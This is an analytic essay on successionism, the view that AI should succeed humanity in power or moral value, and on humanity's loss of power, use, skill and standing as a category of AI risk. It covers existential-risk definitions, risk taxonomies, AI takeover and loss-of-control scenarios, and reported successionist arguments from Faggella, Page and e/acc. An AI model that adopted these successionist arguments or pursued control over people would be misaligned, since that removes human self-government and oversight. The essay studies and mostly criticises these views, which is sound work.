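# Successionism and the Devaluation of Humanity as a Category of AI Risk

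## What successionism and the devaluation of humanity mean

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should succeed humanity as the holder of power over the future, as the bearer of moral value, or both. Devaluation occurs when people and institutions come to treat human effort, or human beings themselves, as worth less because of AI. Both ideas belong to a fairly recent line of thinking about AI risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes most earlier work as dealing either with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, or with AI systems that abruptly seize a decisive advantage. The newer worry is that people could end up without power, use or standing even if nobody attacks humanity.

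Writers disagree about whether such an outcome would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential. They also disagree about where it belongs on the lists of AI risks that regulators, companies and researchers use.

### Four losses in one town

In a hypothetical town, everyone has enough to eat and nobody fears for their safety, but AI systems do all the work and make all the decisions. The residents have lost power because they no longer influence what happens, and they have lost their use because nobody needs their work. They may also have lost their skills or their standing in the eyes of others, but neither loss follows from this description.

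Discussions of AI often conflate these losses, partly because one may cause another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway called "gradual loss of control" in which AI displaces human labour, people may lose their autonomy as a result, and they finally cannot afford to survive. Each step is a separate event, and the sequence could stop at any of them.

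Disempowerment means that humans can no longer influence what happens to them and to their societies. Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and they distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through owning capital or receiving a basic income, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. The town is a clear case of relative disempowerment.

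Mueller and Snell (2026) object that even people who write at length about "loss of control" seldom establish what control is. Their working definition is based on the "setting and getting of goals". By that definition, the residents do well at getting goals, since they have dinner, medicine and quiet streets, but badly at setting them, since somebody else chose those goals.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss of power. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives of their own, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales has in mind AI systems that actively seize power, but his distinctions also apply to the town, even if its rulers gained power peacefully. If the residents can still marry,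 make friends and fill their days as they like, they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

Domination is harder to judge. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its good. Such a coach has power over the players without disempowering them. The town's AI might resemble the coach if the residents had agreed to its rule and it answered to their interests. But an AI that could overrule the residents whenever it liked might still dominate them, even if it never used that power.

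The residents could get their jobs back and still have no power. They could bake, nurse and teach well, and their neighbours could honour them for it, while an AI administration set the taxes, wrote the laws and ignored every petition.

Displacement is the loss of use, in which AI takes over roles that humans held, such as jobs, offices or relationships. It too can happen alone. Suppose the residents own the machines and vote on what the machines should do, and the machines carry out the decisions. No one has a job, but people keep up joinery and mathematics for pleasure, and nobody thinks less of a neighbour for being idle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its "replacement doctrine" predicts that AI will take over some or most human tasks, and its "extinction doctrine" predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI, with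 extinction or permanent disempowerment the likely result.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series whose writers include the machine-learning researcher Rudolf Laine, is pessimistic about whether people who own property but do not work could keep their political power. It argues that once automation removes the need for regular people, states and companies no longer have an incentive to care about them. This is a causal claim that people who are no longer needed lose power, so it requires a mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for lacking one.

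Enfeeblement is the loss of skill. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines it as humans becoming physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI systems. It proposes that societies watch for the decline with agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skill, so enfeeblement is probably the easiest of the four losses to detect. After twenty years with AI assistants, the town's residents might still hold every job and office, though none of them could plan a route or work out a dose of medicine unaided. Their decisions would still take effect as long as the assistants obeyed.

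But that version of the town looks unstable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people who rely on AI for financial planning or career decisions may lose the ability to recognise when its advice is inappropriate. A council that cannot tell good advice from bad can make little use of its formal authority. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) puts the steps in a different order. AI first outcompetes humans until relying on human judgement no longer makes sense, and then people's skills decline.

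Devaluation, the loss of standing, is the hardest to see because the residents may keep all their rights, jobs and abilities. But people stop going to a play once they learn that a human wrote it, and when a resident dies in an accident, the neighbours mind about as much as they would mind a broken tram. The play is an example of devaluing human effort, while the accident shows the much worse problem of devaluing people themselves.

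*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" as a class of risk, which includes a reduced appreciation for human skills. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the devaluation of people themselves. Societies have denied some groups full personhood and used the denial to justify exploitation and violence. The paper suggests that the opposite change, extending personhood to AI, could also dilute the status of humans, but it does not estimate how likely this is.

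People can also keep their standing after losing the rest. In the town as first described, the AI systems and the residents might all regard every human life as precious, even though the residents would have no work to do and no say in how the town is run.

### A belief about what should happen

Unlike the four losses, successionism is an opinion about what ought to happen or what would be acceptable. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave it the name in 2024, "for lack of a better term", in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He defines a successionist as someone who foresees that machines will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepts it. The definition therefore covers people who accept this outcome without calling it good. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* adds a weaker version that accepts AI dominance over humans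 without extinction, and gives Geoffrey Hinton's idea of a "maternal" AI as an example. This version includes people who hope for a kindly machine guardian, many of whom would not expect to be called successionists.

In a 2026 essay, Laine classifies successionist views by their content. One kind, control successionism, holds that AI judgement, not human judgement, should steer the future. A mild version holds only that incorruptible AI systems would make possible better institutions than bureaucracies staffed by people, which Laine finds entirely reasonable. The most extreme version holds that humans should make no choices or judgements about the future of the world, or even about the course of their own lives. Handover, which means placing AI in positions of authority on the ground that this serves human interests, can be close to the mild version.

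Experiential successionism holds that the experiences of AI minds could make a world without humans as good as a human one, or better. Laine traces both forms of successionism to the idea that moral value is abstract and has no special tie to humans. Laine argues against successionism, and a defender might well describe their common root differently.

Someone could hold either form of successionism about the town without holding the other. A control successionist would approve of how the town makes decisions, and might do so for the residents' sake. An experiential successionist need not care who decides, but would not necessarily see a loss if the residents died out and AI minds with lives at least as rich replaced them. Someone could also believe that such minds would matter as much as humans do and still insist that humans decide whether to create them.

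### How the belief and the state connect

A town can lose everything on the list even if it has no successionists and nobody wants the result. One baker buys a machine because the baker across the road has one. The council starts following a planning system because the system makes fewer mistakes, and eventually the council stops meeting. Kulveit and colleagues describe this sort of pressure throughout economies and states, where decision-makers who resist replacing humans are displaced by those who don't. A town full of successionists would still keep its jobs and votes if it had no capable AI.

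Successionism may help to bring about the devaluation of humanity. Critch expects a minority of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power as that economy grows. Technical work on making AI obedient would not prevent this, since obedient systems would also obey successionists. Critch bases this expectation largely on conversations with colleagues, which are some evidence that the attitude exists but much weaker evidence of how common it is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an ideology hostile to humans has until now needed humans to spread it, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

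Influence may also run in the other direction, with successionism becoming more attractive as humans lose more. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that the prospect of becoming obsolete causes a kind of grief in advance, and that people close to AI development feel a further strain because they know the arguments about its dangers and speed it up anyway. He argues that ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to spread. Successionism can relieve it because if humans are a sorry species, their replacement is less of a tragedy, and the people building the replacement may even be heroes.

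The mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements of it. One reader commented that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about the spread of concern for AI safety. The objection is fair on the question of truth, because explaining why a belief spreads does not show that it is false. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but sets aside most of the argument for that view.

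The word "successionism" is itself part of this dispute. Critch, who coined it, fears what it describes. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from a gathering of technologists sympathetic to the view, some of whom did not use the label for themselves. The article also ties the movement to the authoritarian right and calls for a new humanism to defeat it.

### What a risk taxonomy is for

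A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named classes, usually to guide research, regulation or assessment. Many exist, and they are hard to reconcile. Slattery and colleagues gathered 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and sorted them into 24 subdomains; the average taxonomy covered eight. Terms also vary in meaning. "Privacy" may mean that a model does not leak its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

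The four losses are spread across Slattery and colleagues' scheme. Power and skill share a subdomain, "loss of human agency and autonomy", whose description mentions both people who feel disempowered and people who become "cognitively enfeebled". Lost jobs come under inequality and declining employment quality. Devalued effort has its own subdomain, but no subdomain covers the standing of human beings as such.

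This matters because institutions use lists of risks to make decisions. Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use their taxonomies to allocate resources, and that researchers use the gaps in them to decide what to study. These lists have a more direct effect in law. The Georgetown research centre CSET explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but they have to identify those risks themselves. Company practice follows such texts, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its safety work aligns with the European code and California's law on frontier AI.

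Lists of risks also determine what companies test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal process for tracking dangerous capabilities, covers a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Cyberattack capability is on the list, and in August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the "critical" level in a forthcoming model, Astra. A slow decline in the standing of human beings might be irreversible, but it is hard to say what evaluation would measure it.

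Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of the risks they collected, so a risk's inclusion on their list does not show how large it is. Even so, anyone who wants to add the devaluation of humanity to such a list has three objections to answer. The first is that the category is so vague that two careful assessors could visit the same town and disagree about whether its people had lost any standing. The second is that it repeats harms the lists already contain under other names, such as unemployment and loss of control. The third is that it is so politically loaded that adding it amounts to taking sides against people with a different view of what has value.

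## Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk

Whether losing power, use or standing could be an existential risk depends first on how the term is defined. The best-known definitions, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, include both extinction and futures in which civilisation survives but goes permanently wrong. They differ slightly over who has to survive, and whether a world run by AI, or populated only by AI, counts as a disaster depends largely on that wording.

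### Bostrom's two papers

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. A terminal outcome either kills its victims or, like life imprisonment or permanent enslavement, irreversibly cripples their chances of living the sort of life they aspire to. An existential risk is a global, terminal risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

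Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war. In a "crunch", humankind survives but never develops into "posthumanity", a condition well beyond present human limits. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arises but contains only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because a badly programmed superintelligence has imposed its goals on everyone. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and permanently loses the things we value.

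Bostrom classifies the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch, even though its citizens are content. He does so because a world government too stable to overthrow could keep humanity below the posthuman level forever, not because the citizens have lost their freedom.

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* printed in 2013, kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" but added a word about value. An existential risk now threatens premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new classes refer to technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach:

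- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or goes through endless cycles of collapse and recovery.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Only a small part of the possible value comes about, and nobody can feasibly put this right. Humanity may never use its technology well, or may use it well at first in a way that is bound to decay.
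- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

A world in which people live on comfortably under AI rule would fit most naturally under Bostrom's category of flawed realisation, if it counts as an existential catastrophe at all.

### Who has to survive

Although Bostrom uses the term "human extinction", he defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. He counts life as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He argues that a biological species may not match what we have reason to value, and that it might be very desirable for our descendants to change so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us.

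That passage concerns people who change, not people who die out and are replaced. But Bostrom also discusses replacement in one example of flawed realisation, where machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and the machines turn out to lack consciousness. The future is then rich and capable, but no one experiences it. Bostrom objects to the missing consciousness and does not separately object to the missing humans, so it seems fair to infer that conscious machines could carry "humanity" on.

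Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord uses "humanity" more broadly than the definition alone suggests. MichaelA (2020), in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, quotes a passage in which Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Earlier in the book, Ord contrasts humanity with machines, warning that if machines come to surpass us mentally, we should wonder why humanity would "continue to call the shots".

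Neither definition is limited to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's requires intelligence and an origin on Earth, whereas Ord's requires moral agency and descent from humans. An AI civilisation that did brilliant science but never responded to moral reasons would meet Bostrom's definition but probably not Ord's.

If humans died out and an unrelated intelligent species later evolved on Earth, that species would also be Earth-originating intelligent life, so MichaelA prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants". MichaelA also considers dropping ancestry and defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of the universe's potential for value. Under that definition, the end of humanity might not be an existential catastrophe if aliens were likely to make good use of our part of the universe.

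The wider meaning of "humanity" greatly changes how the definitions apply to the town from the previous section. Someone who knows only the short definitions would probably say that people who permanently lose control of their future have lost their potential. But if the AI in charge is part of humanity, power has only moved from one part of humanity to another. One sentence from Ord, in the passage that MichaelA quotes, supports the first view. It describes our potential as what humanity can achieve through "the combined actions of each and every human". People whose actions no longer shape anything would have little potential in that sense.

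### Dystopias that people might like

Ord recognises three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. In the last, he writes, civilisation remains intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He subdivides such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

The entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes an enforced dystopia as one that only some people want and impose on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but no one can escape it by acting alone. The entry uses an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must take painful electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses, so every citizen hates the rule but obeys it for fear of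 the others.

A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. In the entry's example, which comes from Bostrom, people hand more and more work to digital minds until the world contains no consciousness. This could happen if computers cannot support experience, or if competition favours minds that work more efficiently without it.

The town could fit any of these descriptions if its condition became permanent. Its AI might rule against the residents' will, the residents might have drifted into it through the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or they might like it. But the town would also have to be a dystopia, and residents with good food, good medicine and good friends could reasonably deny that their lives have "little or no value".

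### Four futures

Four possible futures show where the definitions differ. In the first, humans live permanently as healthy, contented dependants of AI systems that make every important decision. In the second, they live this way for a century and then regain control, with no lasting damage. In the third, humans die out and conscious, flourishing AI systems take their place. In the fourth, humans die out and the AI systems that take their place feel nothing.

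Three theories of value help explain the verdicts. Under impartial welfare, well-being counts equally whether a human or a machine has it. Under human self-government, the most important thing is that humans direct their own affairs. Under attachment to humankind, human survival and flourishing have special importance because humans are our own kind. In the columns for Bostrom and Ord, "yes" means the future is an existential catastrophe. In the other columns, it means the future involves a permanent and drastic loss of what the theory treats as valuable.

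| Future | Bostrom | Ord | Impartial welfare | Human self-government | Attachment to humankind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependants for ever | Yes, if most of the attainable value is lost | Unclear; depends on how much value remains and whose potential counts | Yes, if far more well-being was possible | Yes | Probably not, if people keep their minds and culture |
| Comfortable dependants for a century | No | No | No | No, though a grave loss while it lasts | No |
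| Humans extinct, flourishing conscious AI | No | No, if the AI systems are moral agents | No; possibly a gain | Yes | Yes |
| Humans extinct, AI that feels nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every view in the table counts the future with unfeeling AI as a catastrophe, although for different reasons. Under Bostrom's definition, it is a flawed realisation rather than extinction, because machines that do science still count as intelligent life. For someone attached to humankind, the catastrophe happens when the last human dies, whatever the machines do afterwards. The EA Forum entry notes that people whose ethics centre on preventing suffering, a view not included in the table, may see no catastrophe in such a world, since nobody in it suffers.

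The sharpest disagreement is over flourishing AI. If we value welfare impartially, we have no reason to prefer a human's happiness to a machine's equal happiness. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disagrees. In *'Humanity'*, she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so if AI replaces us, humanity has ended, even if the machines can do everything we did. To explain why bodies should matter, she draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. It makes no objective difference which species writes music, but it matters to us that our own kind does.

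This explanation probably won't persuade anyone who lacks the attachment. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who assumes that AI would live much better lives than humans and concludes that we should engineer our own extinction to make room for it. Later proposals for a "worthy successor" follow similar reasoning. Someone who values self-government might take a middle position and accept the replacement if humans had freely chosen it.

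It would also be hard to tell these two futures apart. The EA Forum entry notes that the inhabitants of a world without consciousness might insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living. Anyone who approves of conscious successors therefore has to accept some chance of getting unconscious ones by mistake.

Permanent dependence is the case closest to the worry about humans left without power, but the definitions are least decisive there. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, could well call it an existential catastrophe. The EA Forum entry's reasoning implies that even a world in which everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia if it lasted forever, because so much more was possible. But that reasoning applies equally to a self-governing town of the same size and comfort, because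 it doesn't depend on who holds power. If the AI systems were conscious and very happy, the utilitarian might not object to permanent dependence at all.

People attached to humankind would care how dependence had changed the humans who were dependent. Finneron-Burns imagines humans relying so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence and can no longer make art or scientific discoveries. Under her definition, humanity has then ended, although the species survives. The case would be different if dependent humans still argued, painted and studied. On this theory, enfeeblement is therefore a greater danger than disempowerment, whereas a believer in self-government would consider disempowerment the greater danger.

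### Why permanence matters so much

Under these definitions, the century of dependence is the only future that gets "no" in every column. Bostrom classes even a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Ord excludes "new dark ages" for the same reason.

The line falls there because so many people could live in the future. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because the survivors of the first could still have a billion years of history ahead of them. Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion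 years, at least 10 million billion human lives of normal length are possible.

But this arithmetic would not comfort the people alive during that century. Several generations would be born and die without any say in how the world was run. Such a loss could easily be catastrophic. A catastrophe involves very large harm, but the harm need not be permanent, and laws and companies set different thresholds for how large it must be.

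*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk too high. It criticizes him as callous for calling the worst disasters in history "mere ripples" and for excluding genocide from existential risk. It argues that those who commit genocide try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human, and that this resembles the permanent loss Bostrom describes. The argument shows that a loss can be permanent for one people without being global. It is less persuasive against the definition itself, since two disasters can differ in kind without either being trivial. The distinction is still dangerous in practice, because Bostrom also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should give priority to avoiding existential catastrophe. Under that rule, a century of subjection could easily get too little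 attention.

Timing is also a problem, because temporary and permanent dependence might look exactly the same after fifty years. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by how things actually turn out (*ex post*) or by the prospects beforehand (*ex ante*). An *ex ante* definition can refer either to lost potential or to lost expected value, where expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. *Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed a definition based on expected value.

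Whether a loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how "potential" is defined. Suppose that a self-governing future is worth 100, a permanently dependent one is worth 10, and people who have become dependent have a 1% chance of regaining control. The expected value of their future is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9, so by that measure they have lost almost nine-tenths of their potential. If "potential" means the best future still open to them, they have lost none, because that future is still worth 100. If they then regained control, someone using expected value would have to say that an existential catastrophe had occurred and been undone, while someone judging *ex post* would say that it had never happened.

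For the same reason, a promise that people can reverse a handover means little unless they keep enough power to overrule the AI and some of them still understand the systems.

### Disasters that build up slowly

An existential catastrophe can be "permanent" without being sudden, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) says that discussion of AI has usually assumed it would be sudden. The paper quotes Ord's statement that he understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". It calls this view the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

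Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a single superintelligent system that reaches into every part of society unchecked. Under the accumulative hypothesis, several AI systems each disturb a particular part of society, such as markets or the news, and the disturbances make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

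Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has weakened trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. People might have recovered from any one of these problems alone, but governments can no longer organise a common response.

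The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability estimate. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the same connections can help people recover. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that the process is too complex to predict, accepting that the complexity is real and arguing that it calls for monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs.

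Bostrom's 2002 classification also included slow disasters. One of its classes, the "whimper", is gradual by definition, so Kasirzadeh's contrast fits Bostrom's examples of rogue superintelligence better than it fits his whole classification.

The comfortable town also differs from the 2040 scenario in that it need never collapse. The accumulative hypothesis concerns how a society breaks down, whereas permanent dependence could be stable. Dependence could still make a society more vulnerable to collapse. If nobody in the town can work out a dose of medicine unaided, a long power cut could do far more harm there than in a place where people have kept their skills.

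Kasirzadeh also differs from Bostrom on who has to survive, choosing "humanity" over a wording that covers other intelligent life. The choice is practical, since most writing on AI risk concerns effects on humans and leading AI companies describe their missions as benefiting humanity. Kasirzadeh adds that it does not lessen the moral significance of other sentient beings. If "humanity" has its everyday meaning here, human extinction is an existential catastrophe even if flourishing AI survives.

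### Is "potential" too indefinite?

Several verdicts in the table begin with "if", and a critic could say that this makes the definitions useless for the disputed cases. People who disagree about AI successors disagree about what a good future would contain. If "potential" means the potential for a good future, they can all accept the definition and still disagree.

Bostrom concedes much of this. In the 2002 paper he says that we cannot tell which outcomes are shrieks unless we know what is "desirable". He adds that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later could be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died by then. In the later paper he explains that extinction and stagnation are defined descriptively, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value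 judgment.

His reply is that many useful concepts are partly evaluative. One of his examples is "democracy". A jar of pebbles is plainly not a democracy, even though some real governments are hard to classify without taking a moral position. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that a few people living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused, would be an existential catastrophe if nobody ever reversed it. The reply works for such clear cases, but it doesn't help much with contented dependants and happy machines, which, like the disputed governments, are hard to classify without taking a moral position.

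Bostrom has a better answer for people who must act before the philosophical questions are settled. We can treat an outcome as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even though it may turn out to be harmless. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose badly and be stuck with the result. Since our present ideas about value may be confused, he recommends keeping our options open and improving our ability to judge them.

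This counts against both permanent dependence and human extinction, because each would be very hard to undo. It might also count against a permanent ban on creating conscious AI. It does not clearly favour humans, since Bostrom wants to preserve a future "humanity" that is powerful and wise, and as he uses the word, it could consist of machines.

Others would measure the loss differently. The expected-value definition makes the loss easier to state, but it still needs a theory of value to supply the numbers. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a forum post about that definition, discusses the suggestion that an existential risk is a reduction in the number of available options, but suspects that counting options would end in counting particles and their possible arrangements. Extinction is more concrete but leaves out many bad outcomes in which people survive. "Potential"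 falls between extinction and expected value and may be the best compromise for ordinary use, though it does not settle whether the town has lost anything of existential importance.

### Do the definitions favour posthuman futures?

*Endgame Philosophy* makes the more political complaint that the definitions turn glorious posthuman futures from a possibility into an obligation, so that anything less is a catastrophic failure. The 2002 paper strongly supports this charge. If people stayed human forever, in freedom and good health, their world would be what the paper calls a "crunch", in the same broad category of disaster as nuclear extinction. In the later paper, Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

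The later paper softens the requirement in one respect by replacing posthumanity with technological maturity as the standard. Bostrom notes that a mature civilisation need not use all its technologies, as long as it could easily develop and deploy them. A society that could upload its members' minds to computers but chose not to would not have stagnated. Its future might still be a flawed realisation if uploading would have produced vastly more value, so the change only partly helps people who prefer an ordinary human future.

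Critics have proposed both broadening and narrowing the definition. *Beyond humans* objects that none of Ord's three types of existential catastrophe mentions sentient beings, and proposes extending the definition to all sentient life. Finneron-Burns would narrow it, so that preventing existential risk means preserving human beings, their abilities and their flourishing. Replacement by AI would then be an existential catastrophe without any further argument about value. She accepts the implication that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. Even people strongly attached to humankind may find it hard to believe that a universe of happy nonhuman minds is no better than an empty one.

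## The "Worthy Successor" proposal and the arguments for replacing humanity

Some people think a universe of flourishing nonhuman minds could be far better than one with humans in charge, and that we should try to bring it about. Dan Faggella, who founded the market-research firm Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, argues for this under the name "worthy successor". Laine, who opposes him, thinks Faggella has perhaps spent more time than anyone putting successionism into words.

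### What Faggella proposes

Faggella expects the successor to develop from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports a definition under which the successor would surpass humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value.

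The successor must surpass all of humanity, so a machine that merely outperformed any single person would not qualify. Of the four criteria, only moral value concerns whether the successor matters for its own sake, while capability, intelligence and the ability to survive concern what it can do. The word "subsequently" suggests that Faggella expects moral value to follow from the other three. That is a large assumption, because a system could be highly intelligent and almost indestructible and still feel nothing.

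Elsewhere, Faggella gives consciousness a more central place. On his podcast he asks scientists and philosophers how to define and create a worthy successor, and he interviewed the astronomer Martin Rees for an episode called *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Other guests use "successor" more loosely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses it to mean a whole civilisation in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*.

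*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as one of the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it. According to Laine, Faggella regards permanent human rule as a fantasy and calls it the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who described it in Vox the following May, was allowed to attend only if she agreed not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI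 could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that we cannot imagine, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI and let it direct the evolution of both, though only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said that AI systems have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

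Samuel concludes that this is not a fringe view because the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But people can attend a symposium without agreeing with it, as Carson did, and Faggella's remark to him implies that the view is rare elsewhere. The report does show that at least one person who works at a leading AI company accepts human extinction and says so cheerfully.

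### Where the idea came from

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a similar future, a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". More and more of human culture exists outside our genes, in brains, libraries and computers, but it has always needed people to keep it going. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that Stone Age brains fit modern life badly and that we could build "robot children" who would fit it better.

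In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split later this century over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with trillions of trillions of times our mental capacity. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to prevent this, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves. He expected Cosmists and Terrans to fight a war that would kill billions of people. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he admits that the long term terrifies him and keeps him awake at night.

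The charge of "speciesism" became famous through Elon Musk. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to his testimony, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a speciesist for caring more about humans. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates the meeting to 2015 and reports that Musk called the insult the reason OpenAI exists. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was present, had already described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), where Page defends digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and calls Musk a "specieist". The remark about extinction is less certain, because Musk's account of it supported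 his own case that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gave successionism an online following from 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as bayeslord wrote its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from a physics theory that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this process, and want people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process. They say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect that consciousness will have to move to other hardware to reach the stars.

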